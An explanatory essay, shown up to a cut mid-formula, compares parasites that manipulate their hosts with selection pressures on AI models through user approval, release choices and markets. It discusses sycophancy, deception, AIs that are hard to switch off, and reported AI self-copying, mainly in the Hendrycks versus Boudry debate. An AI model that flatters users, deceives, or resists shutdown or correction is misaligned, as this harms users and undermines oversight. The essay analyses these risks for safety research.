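# Can selection produce AI systems that get people to deploy more of them?

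## How parasites change their hosts' behaviour, and the question this raises about AI

Host manipulation is a change in a host's behaviour that a parasite causes and that helps the parasite reproduce. Biologists have described it in worms, viruses and single-celled parasites. For example, an infected insect may walk into water, or an infected rodent may linger near the smell of cats. The parasites don't plan these changes, however purposeful they look. Natural selection can produce them without foresight, which is why they interest people who study artificial intelligence. AI companies also produce many variants of a system, keep some and drop the rest, and people's reactions to a variant affect whether the company keeps it.

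### Crickets, rodents and cats

A hairworm grows to adulthood inside a land insect, often a cricket, and then has to get into water to mate. Crickets do not normally enter water. *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms* (Coates, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the worm simply makes its host thirsty. Infected crickets and water-deprived crickets were allowed to walk up to a trough. Both groups interacted with the water more than healthy, well-watered crickets did, but the thirsty ones held their heads under, while every infected cricket that touched the water got in completely. Infection changed 27 proteins in the crickets' blood, and thirst changed 17 others. Infected crickets did not head for water from a metre away, so infection seems to change what a cricket does when it reaches the water's edge. The experiment does not support the popular idea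 that the worm steers its host to a pond.

The worm gains a place to breed, while the cricket risks drowning or being eaten in the water. The infection may already have harmed it a lot by then, because hairworms feed on the host's nutrients and can suppress egg production in females and effectively castrate males.

The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can live in any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. It gets from a rat into a cat when the cat eats the rat. Rats have an inborn aversion to the smell of cat urine, and infection weakens or reverses it. In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave rats a choice of areas with different odours, and infected rats spent more of their time in the cat-scented area than uninfected rats did. The parasite carries a gene for an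 enzyme that makes a precursor of dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain. Across three engineered lines of the parasite, infected rats spent more time in the cat-scented area when the gene was more active. The unmodified parasite had a bigger effect than any engineered line, which the team attributes to the engineered lines being less vigorous. Two earlier studies in mice found no link between the gene and changes in behaviour.

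Outside the laboratory, Pardo Gil, Hegglin and colleagues (2023), in *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals*, compared water voles that Swiss cats had brought home with water voles that people had trapped. Seven of the 63 cat-caught voles carried the parasite, and none of the 48 trapped ones did. That is the direction manipulation predicts. But five of the seven infected voles came from a single village in the canton of Zug, and the trapped animals came from around Geneva and Zurich, so local differences in infection could account for some of the gap. (The team did find a cat-borne tapeworm in both groups, so cats had at least fouled the ground in both sets of places.)

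### What the term covers

Every parasite takes something from its host, and a sick host behaves differently from a healthy one, so a definition of manipulation needs a threshold. Hafer‐Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, reserves "host manipulation" for changes that raise the parasite's fitness beyond what it would gain from normal exploitation. Fitness here means the expected number of copies that a variant passes on to the next round. A hairworm exploits a cricket by feeding on it. The cricket's plunge into the trough may count as manipulation, because it gives the worm something that feeding alone would not.

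Manipulation usually harms the host, though the harm can come late. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives first in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, and then has to move into a fish. While the worm is too young to survive the move, the infected copepod becomes less active, and predators are less likely to eat it. Once the worm is ready, the copepod becomes more active, and predators are more likely to eat it. Someone who watched only the first week would see the parasite protecting its host and miss the later harm.

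Biologists describe these effects with Richard Dawkins's term *extended phenotype*. An organism's phenotype is the set of its observable features, which its genes help to produce. Valentino and Greenspan (2019), in *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine*, define the extended phenotype narrowly, as the effects of a gene in one organism that appear in another organism whose cells do not contain the gene. Other writers include any effect of a gene outside the body that carries it, such as a bird's nest. Under either definition, the cricket's plunge can be a trait of the hairworm, even though the cricket performs it.

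### Selection without foresight

Selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies than others become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. It requires existing variation. Hairworms differ slightly, for instance in the substances they release, and some of these differences will happen to affect what a cricket does at the water's edge.

The differences also have to pass from parent to offspring. The clearest evidence that they can comes from baculoviruses, which infect caterpillars. Healthy caterpillars of the moth *Lymantria dispar* hide in the soil by day and come out to feed at night. Infected ones, as the review *Baculoviruses* describes, climb to the treetops, die there and liquefy, so that virus falls onto the leaves below. *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae* reports that virologists disrupted the climbing by deleting a single viral gene,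 *egt*, and restored it by putting the gene back. A virus passes its genes to its descendants, so they inherit the effect on caterpillars. The finding does not hold for every species. In a different moth, *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* found that *egt* seemed to matter mainly because it kept the caterpillar alive long enough to climb.

When worms vary and pass on their traits, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ordinary worms get 2 in every 100 hosts into water and a variant gets 3. Other things equal, the variant leaves 50% more offspring in each generation. If it starts as one worm in a thousand, it makes up more than three quarters of the population after twenty generations. No worm needs a representation of water, crickets or its own descendants for this to happen. Cloutier (2013) states in *Host manipulation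 by parasites*, a review of a book on the subject, that parasite evolution has no goal or direction.

Selection can produce parasites that change their hosts' behaviour without anyone understanding the mechanism. Certain nematodes, which belong to a different phylum from hairworms, also have to leave their insect hosts in water or on wet ground, and their hosts seek water too. *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects* (Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) treats this as apparent convergent evolution, meaning that the two lineages evolved the same effect separately. It also describes the molecular basis as poorly understood, more than 140 years after naturalists first recorded the behaviour.

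### Three explanations of a changed host

An infected animal sometimes behaves oddly in a way that benefits the parasite. The parasite's genes may have evolved to cause the behaviour. The behaviour may also be an adaptation of the host that leaves an infected animal better off than behaving normally would. Or it may be a by-product that helps the parasite spread, although selection never favoured it for doing so. The parasite benefits in each case, so the benefit alone does little to show which explanation is correct.

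A host's own adaptation to infection is easy to underrate as an explanation for its changed behaviour. *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* (Jensen, Weidner and colleagues, 2023) models a young fish with a parasite that only takes energy. For each week of the fish's growth, the model finds the hormone levels that give it the best chance of reaching adulthood. The best response to infection is more appetite, faster growth and riskier foraging, so predators eventually catch more of the infected fish. A field biologist would recognise all the signs of manipulation, and several of the changes raise the parasite's fitness, but the parasite in the model has no way to manipulate the fish. Even the hairworm case could be explained this way. Cloutier suggests that the cricket may be bathing to get rid of its worm, since it sometimes survives and comes out without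 it.

The best support for the by-product explanation comes from an experiment without a parasite. Paper wasps that carry the insect *Xenos vesparum* abandon their nests and gather in places where the parasite mates. Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, reports that six of 13 wasps deserted their nests after researchers put a sterile piece of nylon thread into their abdomens, compared with one of 13 handled in the same way but not implanted. This is a small pilot from an incomplete archive, and Starks offers it as an illustration, but it is enough to show that wasps can desert their nests, the first step of the "zombie" sequence, without a living parasite. Starks adds that manipulation may begin as a by-product. If a generic reaction to injury happens to help the parasite, selection can then favour any parasite variant that prolongs or strengthens the reaction.

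These explanations conflict in the case of *Toxoplasma*. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) found that infected mice became less cautious about predators in general. The mice investigated fox odour, stayed in the open near an anaesthetised rat and even approached the experimenter's hand. The changes were stronger in mice with more parasite cysts in the brain, and the team links them to inflammation. This looks much more like brain damage that happens to help the parasite than a mechanism that specifically reduces fear of cats. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues reply that mice are a poor test of a subtle effect because they get much sicker than rats. Both groups could be right about the animal they studied. The Swiss vole findings don't settle the question, because voles that had lost their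 fear of all predators would also be caught by cats.

Pooling many studies does not settle which changes in host behaviour are true manipulation. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) pooled 207 studies of parasitic worms that reach their next host when that host eats the current one. Worms that were ready to move on made their hosts more exposed to predators, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, while the average effect of immature worms was close to zero. This difference would be expected if selection had shaped the timing. But older worms are also generally bigger and hungrier, and *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites* (Hafer and Milinski, 2015) found evidence that the energy a parasite drains can be enough to make its host take risks. The 2026 analysis also counted every change that plausibly helped transmission,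 because biologists disagree about which ones are true manipulation.

### The question about AI

Could training on user approval, release decisions and market competition favour AI models whose behaviour leads people to use, keep and copy them, even if no model intends this? The "host" here is the user, buyer or developer whose behaviour the copying depends on. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that the conditions for such selection exist, since AI lineages replicate through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power, capital and attention, none of which requires an intention to reproduce. Whether this is evolution in Darwin's sense depends on what exactly people copy. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) compares neural-network designs to a virus that cannot reproduce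 outside its bacterial host, because human evaluation determines which designs survive. This dependence does not imply harm, since wheat depends just as completely on farmers without harming them.

The way chatbots are made shows where unequal copying could come in. A chatbot begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of text. It can then continue almost any text in almost any tone, including a flattering one, because people write in all those tones. Developers then adjust the weights further. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second network to predict those picks, then change the chatbot's weights so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely. They also reward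 the chatbot for passing automated checks, such as whether its code works, which don't depend on anyone's approval.

This work leaves a company with several candidate versions. Staff compare them on standard tests, try them out, and may show different versions to different groups of users. The company releases one and shelves the others. After release, people subscribe, build products on the model, recommend it, or stop using it. Some months later the company releases a successor, and it eventually retires the old model. The successor may start from the old model's weights, learn from its answers, or reuse its data and training recipe. A series of models connected in this way is called a lineage.

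Some traits can be copied more than others at every stage of this path. Training makes some habits of answering more common and others rarer. Developers then choose one of several candidates to release. A popular model attracts more use, revenue and imitation, so later models are likely to keep more of its traits. One difference from crickets and worms is that the people involved have intentions. A company that picks the version with more thumbs up intends to please its customers, but it may not know that flattery was part of what pleased them.

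*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts or their interests support. *Cognition spaces* (2026) cites documented cases in OpenAI's GPT-4o to illustrate the risk when people and language models shape each other. *User signals* are data from real users, such as thumbs up, choices between two answers, and return visits, that developers use to train or choose models. *Engagement optimization* means training or choosing models by how much or how often people use them. Neither practice is harmful in itself, but a return visit looks the same in the company's records whether it comes from a student who finally understood integration or from someone whose bad business plan the chatbot praised.

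Suppose a chatbot ends most of its answers by offering to do something more. The offers may simply be useful, because people often need the next step and forget to ask. Or the model may have an internal aim of staying in use and make the offers to serve that aim. Or selection may have favoured the habit, because versions that made such offers drew more return visits and the company trained on those visits or used them to choose between versions. In that last case, the habit spread because it raised deployment, even if nothing inside the model refers to deployment.

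The three can overlap. A habit can spread because it is useful, as should happen in a market. A model could also be motivated to get deployed even though selection never favoured that motivation, perhaps because its training text included many stories about robots that fear being switched off. We may not be able to tell these cases apart by watching the model in training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects among possible motivations, stresses that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

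The biologists' explanations also apply to AI. If people come back more often because the chatbot saves them time, the change in their behaviour is their own adaptation, and it benefits them. If the offers came from customer-service prose in the training text, and popularity merely followed, they are a by-product, though later rounds of training could strengthen it in the way Starks describes for wasps. Researchers could distinguish a by-product from a selected trait with a test like the one the virologists ran on *egt*. They would remove the approval or engagement signal from training, see whether the habit fades, and then restore the signal.

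## Identify what is copied, who copies it and who benefits

Suppose that a chatbot that habitually ends its answers by offering to do more becomes popular, and its maker doubles the number of machines that run it. A rival company trains its own chatbot partly on those answers, and that chatbot picks up the habit. A year later the first company retires its model, but the successor keeps making offers. Copies of the original model's weights have multiplied and then disappeared, while the habit has spread to more chatbots. So a claim that selection favours certain AI systems means little unless we know what is being counted.

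### Five things that could spread

Arguments about AI evolution use at least five units, often without naming them. The times in the table are rough.

| Unit | A copy | A generation | How features pass on | Host | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | The same file on another machine | One round of copying | Exact duplication | The developer, or whoever downloads the file | Minutes to hours |
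| Lineage | A successor model | One release | Reused weights, data, training recipe or answers | The developer who decides what to build on | Months to a year or more |
| Trait in the weights | The same habit in a later or rival model | One round of training, or one release | Training on users' reactions or on another model's answers | Users whose reactions count, and the developer | Weeks to months |
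| Persona pattern | The same text in another chat | One passing-on between users or chats | The text itself, plus a model able to play the part | The user who carries it | Minutes to days |
| Company | A spin-off or imitator | One new firm | Staff, code and routines | Customers and investors | Years |

Weights are the easiest unit to count, but the count shows little about selection. Every machine that runs a given version of a chatbot holds the same weights, so one copy can't spread more than another by behaving differently. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* describes most computer viruses similarly: they multiply at different rates but have no source of variation. However, when a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, adjust them and publish the result, and other people can build on the adjustments they like.

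Lineages of models vary, but they inherit traits less regularly than animals do. An animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents. A new model can get its data from its predecessor, its architecture from a rival's paper and its manner from another company's chatbot, and engineers can replace whole components at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less the more lineages mix in this way.

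That is a problem for lineages but not obviously for traits. Bacteria pick up resistance genes from distantly related bacteria, which blurs the family tree but helps the gene spread. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this to AI in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). For questions about deployment, the trait is probably the most useful unit, because users react to a model's habits rather than to its files, and a habit can persist after the model that had it is gone.

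Traits are also hard to trace. Two chatbots may share a habit because one learned it from the other, because both learned it from the same customer-service prose, or because users rewarded it in each of them separately. One chatbot's habit would be a copy of the other's only in the first case.

Persona patterns can spread without the developer's involvement. A user pastes in text that makes a chatbot adopt a character, likes the result and passes the text on, all without changing the model's weights. Companies hardly reproduce. They grow, shrink and imitate each other, usually by copying product features.

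### Lewontin's conditions and the GPT models

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard test for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness must be heritable, so that successful parents tend to have successful offspring. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) applies a looser version to AI. He replaces heritable fitness with "retention", which requires only that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. He argues that even a model trained from scratch meets this condition if its developers reuse an effective architecture, dataset or training environment.

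OpenAI's GPT models are a reasonable test case for this. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with other models in between. It also updated GPT-4o several times without changing the name.

These models clearly differ in manner as well as ability, and so do the candidates a company compares before a release. But the public mostly sees the ones the company chose, so an outsider can't tell what it rejected.

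Inheritance between GPT models is likely but hard to document, because OpenAI has published little about which weights, data or answers it reuses from one model to the next. Similar behaviour in two models is only weak evidence that one inherited it from the other.

Copying is unequal, since OpenAI gives some versions to a vast number of people and shelves others. It is less clear how much the models' own traits contribute to this. GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT when it came out, so it had an enormous number of users before most of them had formed any opinion of it. It got those users largely because of the company's brand and default settings. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich consider a process more Darwinian the more success depends on an individual's own features and the less on accident or circumstance.

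The GPT models meet the conditions in a minimal sense, but their sales figures would be poor evidence of selection for any particular habit. Candidate models and unnamed updates would provide better evidence, because a company can compare two versions that share a brand, a price and most of their training.

This process can also spread a trait faster than evolution does in hairworms, where even a successful variant needs many generations to become common. A company can pick one candidate model and give it to every user, so a habit that one candidate in five had on Monday could be in nearly every conversation by Tuesday. But a company makes few such choices, and each time it has to choose a whole model. If it picks a candidate for its good code, and that candidate also flatters users, the flattery spreads too.

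### The dispute over whether this is Darwinian

Hendrycks thinks that meeting the minimal conditions is already a reason to worry. Anything that affects adoption contributes to an AI's fitness, including merely appearing useful as well as being useful, so he expects training on human judgments to encourage sycophancy. Being hard to switch off could also help, because a company is more likely to drop a system that is easy to deactivate than one that has become entangled in its daily operations. He uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an AI's information at others' expense, so none of this requires intent. He predicts that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AIs that deceive people and gain power.

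One of his own examples, Internet Explorer, is evidence against this. Microsoft stopped users from removing the browser and required it for access to certain websites. People abandoned it anyway once it became slow, unstable and insecure, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Being hard to remove may have delayed the browser's decline, but it did not prevent it. Users can leave like this only if a rival product exists and they notice that the old one is worse. Both conditions are easier to meet with a browser that fails to load pages than with a chatbot that gives agreeable bad advice.

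Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's minimal definition but deny that selfish AI follows from it. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition that covers any kind of selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs got those instead. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Current AI is domesticated by that criterion, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

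They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality and keep full control over which ones it copied. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a longer warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they discuss "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

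Their evidence about ecosystems includes Tierra, an experiment from more than 30 years ago in which small self-copying programs competed for computer memory and processing time. Nobody set the programs a goal. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs, and the hosts then evolved resistance. So digital parasitism can arise without anyone designing it and without the parasite being intelligent. But the programs in Tierra copied themselves and exploited other programs, unlike a chatbot that depends on people to copy it.

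The breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely resemble Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree mainly about how close current AI is to the dangerous kind and how much protection breeding gives. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves and the system keeps the promising variants. Müller and his co-authors present it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring.

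The three authors also doubt that animal breeding is a good guide. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders selected animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode control. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outstrip the best human players and are no harder to control than before. That is a fair counterexample to the idea that ability brings a desire to dominate, but a weaker one when the concern is persuasion, because nobody selects chess programs by how much people like talking to them.

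In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, a condensed version of his case, together with a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

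Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by outward features, and that they shaped dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

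The behaviors of an ordinary commercial chatbot spread because developers, buyers and users keep choosing it. The breeder scenario is therefore the relevant one, though much of this debate is about AIs that might one day copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich make a strong case that selection by people is not blind evolution, but the breeders could still be manipulated.

### Can breeders be the hosts?

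The PNAS paper asks, in a passage that Boudry quotes, "who was controlling whom" when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more of its active ingredient, THC. Boudry thinks the question is empty, because one could equally say that a poodle's genes manipulate people by making the poodle fluffy. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels in their joint paper: people bred the dogs for floppy ears because they found them cute, and saying that the genes schemed adds nothing to the explanation.

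A breeder's intentions explain a spaniel's floppy ears because the breeder wanted floppy ears, could see them and got them. But a developer who wants honest and useful answers, and trains on the ones that users rate highly, may end up with a flattering chatbot that nobody set out to make. The developer's intentions explain why there was a selection process, but to explain why it produced flattery, we also need to know how flattery affects the users who rate the answers.

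Darwin described something close to this as "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. He placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Boudry describes much of domestication as the work of thousands of separate breeders, often acting unconsciously. He finds this reassuring because people with different tastes pull in different directions, as they did with dogs, and so are less likely to produce one dominant type. His argument holds where tastes differ, but if nearly everyone enjoys praise, thousands of independent choosers will all push chatbots towards praising their users.

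In his account of domesticated AI, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers press for systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, to the point of being "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He is probably right that domestication produces sycophancy, but sycophancy can also harm users a lot.

The PNAS paper adds that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, and a platform that builds on the model may then select for engagement. Boudry accepts that this could cause social harm and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He argues that the harm comes from a human intention to make money rather than from blind evolution. This tells us whom to hold responsible, but the smoker is a host in either case.

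A trait counts as host manipulation only if it spreads further than it would through usefulness alone. The spaniel does not qualify, at least with respect to its owner. Sugar beet is harder to classify, because the grower who chose the sweeter plant made money, while any harm fell on the people who ate the sugar. A chatbot, too, may harm someone other than the person who selects it.

Boudry also objects, in *What Does AI Want?*, that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone. In biology, the future numbers of a deceiver's genes depend on the deception, whereas a model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives. This is true of a model whose developer ignores users' reactions. But if the developer trains the next version on thumbs up, an answer that misleads someone into approving of it makes similar answers more likely in that version. This is the kind of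 feedback loop that Boudry says is missing, though it spreads the habit of giving such answers rather than any single copy of the model.

He also observes that laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive, so deception should lower a model's fitness. But this applies only when the laboratory notices the deception. A deceptive answer that users enjoy and nobody reports would not trigger retraining.

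In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models lack drives of their own because, unlike organisms, they do not have to maintain themselves. He says they produce things for others and get their goals from users' prompts. If he is right, that counts against the idea of a chatbot that wants to survive, but not against the idea of a habit that spreads because people reward it. A baculovirus, for example, spreads by making caterpillars climb trees, though it has no metabolism of its own and presumably no desires.

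### Gradient descent is not natural selection

A more technical objection is that training works differently from natural selection. Developers train a model by gradient descent, in which an algorithm scores the model's output, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. The algorithm repeats this many times on a single model, with no rivals or offspring. Mutations also arise whether or not they help, whereas gradient descent calculates in advance which small changes should help.

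The objection is correct if the unit of selection is a whole model, because during a training run there is no population of models for selection to act on. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who makes a similar point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

Training resembles natural selection more closely if we treat answers as the unit. During reward-based training, a model typically produces several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The answers vary, some score higher than others, and the updated weights make later answers more like the ones that scored well. This looks more like an animal learning from rewards than like a species evolving, but it matters little whether we call it learning or selection. The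 later choice between finished candidates is selection in the ordinary sense, and gradient descent produces the variants.

For deployment, the source of the score matters more than what the process is called. If the score comes from users' approval, training favours whatever wins approval, including flattery, whereas popularity plays no part if the score comes from automated tests. Gradient descent may produce approval-winning behaviour faster than natural selection would, because it doesn't have to wait for a useful variant to arise by chance. The fact that the mechanism is not Darwinian is therefore little reassurance.

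The objection weakens some of Hendrycks's predictions. Being hard to switch off helps a model stay in service, but gradient descent will favour that trait only if it also raises the training score. Otherwise, the trait would have to arise in some other way, for example as a by-product, and then spread because companies kept the models that had it.

### Who benefits

A trait can spread without benefiting the model that carries it, though somebody else may gain a great deal from its spread. In 2025 the philosopher Rachael Brown and the biologist Rob Brooks made a similar argument about smartphones in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. In their summary for general readers, which ScienceAlert republished, they write that the relationship between people and phones began as a mutualism, in which both partners gain. Phones helped people keep in touch and find their way. Later, some of the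 most popular apps came to benefit their makers and advertisers more than their users, who suffered lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.

Biologists know of mutualists that became parasites, and the reverse. Brown and Brooks use the cleaner wrasse as an example of a relationship that can shift either way. This small reef fish eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish, but sometimes it cheats and bites them. The larger fish may then chase it away or stop visiting, which deters most cleaners from cheating. This only works if the larger fish notices the bite and can leave. Brown and Brooks argue that phone users struggle to do either, because companies do not advertise how their apps hold attention, and because banks and governments have moved their services onto phones.

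The argument is an analogy, and the summary does not measure whether phones do people more harm than good. The same phone may help someone manage diabetes and also keep them scrolling until two in the morning. Brown and Brooks allow for this by comparing users and phones to hosts and parasites "at least some of the time". It makes more sense to judge a phone or a chatbot feature by feature than as a whole.

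The beneficiary in their account is a company. According to the journal article, as quoted by Downes (2025), a phone's activity partly reflects "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it". The phone itself gains nothing from being used. Brooks makes a related point in Open Forum, writing that domesticated AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine". Boudry and Friederich's criterion for domestication is about who controls reproduction, which leaves open whose interests the breeding serves. A chatbot's users do not control its reproduction, even when their reactions influence it.

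If the company benefits from a harmful habit, foresight can be part of the explanation. Staff can design a feature to hold attention without rounds of variation and selection, so an investigator would look at what they measured, knew and discussed. If the habit arose through selection that nobody intended, the same records might show only that the version with more return visits was repeatedly selected.

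How a company makes money also affects which habits we should expect to last. A company that earns its money from advertising gains from nearly every extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has to pay for the computing behind every answer, so it may profit most from customers who subscribe but rarely use the product. A habit that increases use could therefore make money for the first company and lose money for the second.

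If the chatbot's closing offers help people finish what they came to do, the users gain, and the company probably does too. If the offers mostly keep people chatting after they have what they need, the advertising company gains at the users' expense, much as Brown and Brooks describe. At the company with the flat fee, pointless offers waste the users' time and the company's computing power. The habit could still survive there if users rated the offers highly and the company trained on the ratings. Both the users and the company would then be hosts to a habit that benefits neither.

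## Check whether the conditions for manipulation hold

A habit that could spread by manipulating people won't necessarily do so. Many parasites don't change their hosts' behaviour, even though close relatives do. Biologists have studied why for decades, and have worked out conditions under which a parasite that manipulates its host leaves more offspring than one that doesn't. These conditions also help in judging a chatbot, although they have predicted the behaviour of real parasites less well than one might hope.

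### When manipulation pays

Poulin (1994), in *The evolution of parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, argued that a parasite often cannot spend the same energy on both changing its host and growing, so selection should optimise manipulation rather than maximise it. He predicted that parasites would put more effort into manipulation when few would reach the next host without it, when the parasite or its infected host has a short life, when each parasite produces few offspring, when more of the hosts carry the parasite, and when fewer parasites share each host.

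An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose manipulation reduces a parasite's chance of surviving until transmission by 10%, but turns half of the transmissions that would otherwise fail into successes. If a parasite that leaves its host alone succeeds with baseline probability *p*, a manipulator succeeds with probability 0.9 × (*p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*)).

| Baseline transmission | Success without manipulation | Success with manipulation | Effect of manipulating |
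|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.495 | Almost five times as many successes |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.675 | 35% more |
| About 82% | 0.82 | 0.82 | None |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.855 | 5% fewer |

At a baseline of 90%, only one transmission in ten would fail anyway, so manipulation can prevent few failures, but it still reduces the parasite's survival by the full 10%. The break-even point depends heavily on the size of that reduction. If manipulation reduced survival by only 1%, it would benefit the parasite up to a baseline of about 98%. A high baseline is therefore good protection only against manipulation that substantially reduces the parasite's survival.

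Sometimes a parasite needs no extra resources to change its host's behaviour. Hafer and Milinski infected sticklebacks with one or two tapeworms that reproduce in birds. A worm that is too young to survive in a bird should, if it manipulates at all, keep the fish out of danger. But after a simulated heron attack, fish that carried an old worm and a young one eventually resumed feeding sooner than fish with only an old one. The second worm seems to have made the fish hungrier and therefore bolder. If hunger alone makes the fish as reckless as is best for the worm, selection would not favour a separate mechanism.

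The benefit is also hard to judge from the behaviour, because a fairly modest change in behaviour can have a much larger effect on transmission. Lafferty and Kuris (2012) describe a parasitic flatworm that settles on the brains of killifish. In an aquarium, infected fish showed conspicuous behaviours four times as often as healthy fish, but birds were 30 times as likely to eat infected fish.

### The wrong next host

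A reckless host may also attract dead-end predators, which the parasite cannot live in. According to Hafer‐Hahmann, the biologists Seppälä and Jokela predicted that frequent dead-end predation should select against manipulation, or favour manipulation that attracts only predators the parasite can live in.

Real parasites often fall somewhere in between. *Host manipulation by parasites in the world of dead-end predators* describes an experiment with a worm that lives in isopods, which are small crustaceans, and needs to get into a perch. Infection made the isopods easier prey for perch and, to a lesser extent, for dragonfly larvae, in which the worm can't complete its life cycle. Jacquin, Mori and colleagues, in *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*, studied a different worm, which reproduces in birds. It changed its crustacean host's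 behaviour in a non-specific way, but birds still ate more of the infected animals.

Such crude manipulation can benefit a parasite if few hosts would otherwise get eaten. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the right predator eats 5% of hosts, the wrong one eats another 5%, and the rest die of other causes. A parasite that triples both risks loses three times as many offspring to the wrong predator, but it also raises its success rate from 5% to 15%. If each predator already ate 45% of hosts, the same manipulation could add at most five percentage points to the success rate, because the two predators would have only the remaining 10% of hosts to split.

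Boillat and colleagues argue that a general loss of fear in rodents can be adaptive for *Toxoplasma*, depending on how much danger the rodent was in to begin with. They add that the parasite can still spread when a predator other than a cat eats the rodent, since it can also pass between intermediate hosts without reproducing sexually. So it is worth checking whether a transmission that seems wasted actually is.

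### Competitors that share the benefit

Hosts often carry several parasites. If one of them makes a cricket jump into water, the others get into the water too. Cézilly, Perrot-Minnot and Rigaud (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation*, describe manipulation as a form of public good, which leaves it open to cheats that benefit without contributing. In the example with a 10% baseline, a manipulator succeeds with probability 0.495. A free rider in the same host does better, with probability 0.55, because it gets the improved transmission without the loss of survival. Both do far better than they would in a host without a manipulator.

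Vickery and Poulin (2009), in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*, used game theory to calculate how much effort to expect. In their main model, a parasite's fitness is

*W* = (1 − *x* − *N*/*K*) × (*p*₀ + *bNx̄*).

Here *x* is the share of future reproduction that the parasite gives up to manipulate its host, and *x̄* is the average share among the *N* parasites in the host. *K* is the number of parasites the host can support, *p*₀ is baseline transmission, and *b* is the efficiency of manipulation. The first bracket contains the losses that each parasite bears individually, and the second contains the chance of transmission, which all of them share.

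Vickery and Poulin then looked for the effort *x\** that no rare variant could beat. If the parasites do not compete for food, the answer is

*x\** = (*R* − *p*₀/*b*) / (*R* + *N*), where *R* = 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*,

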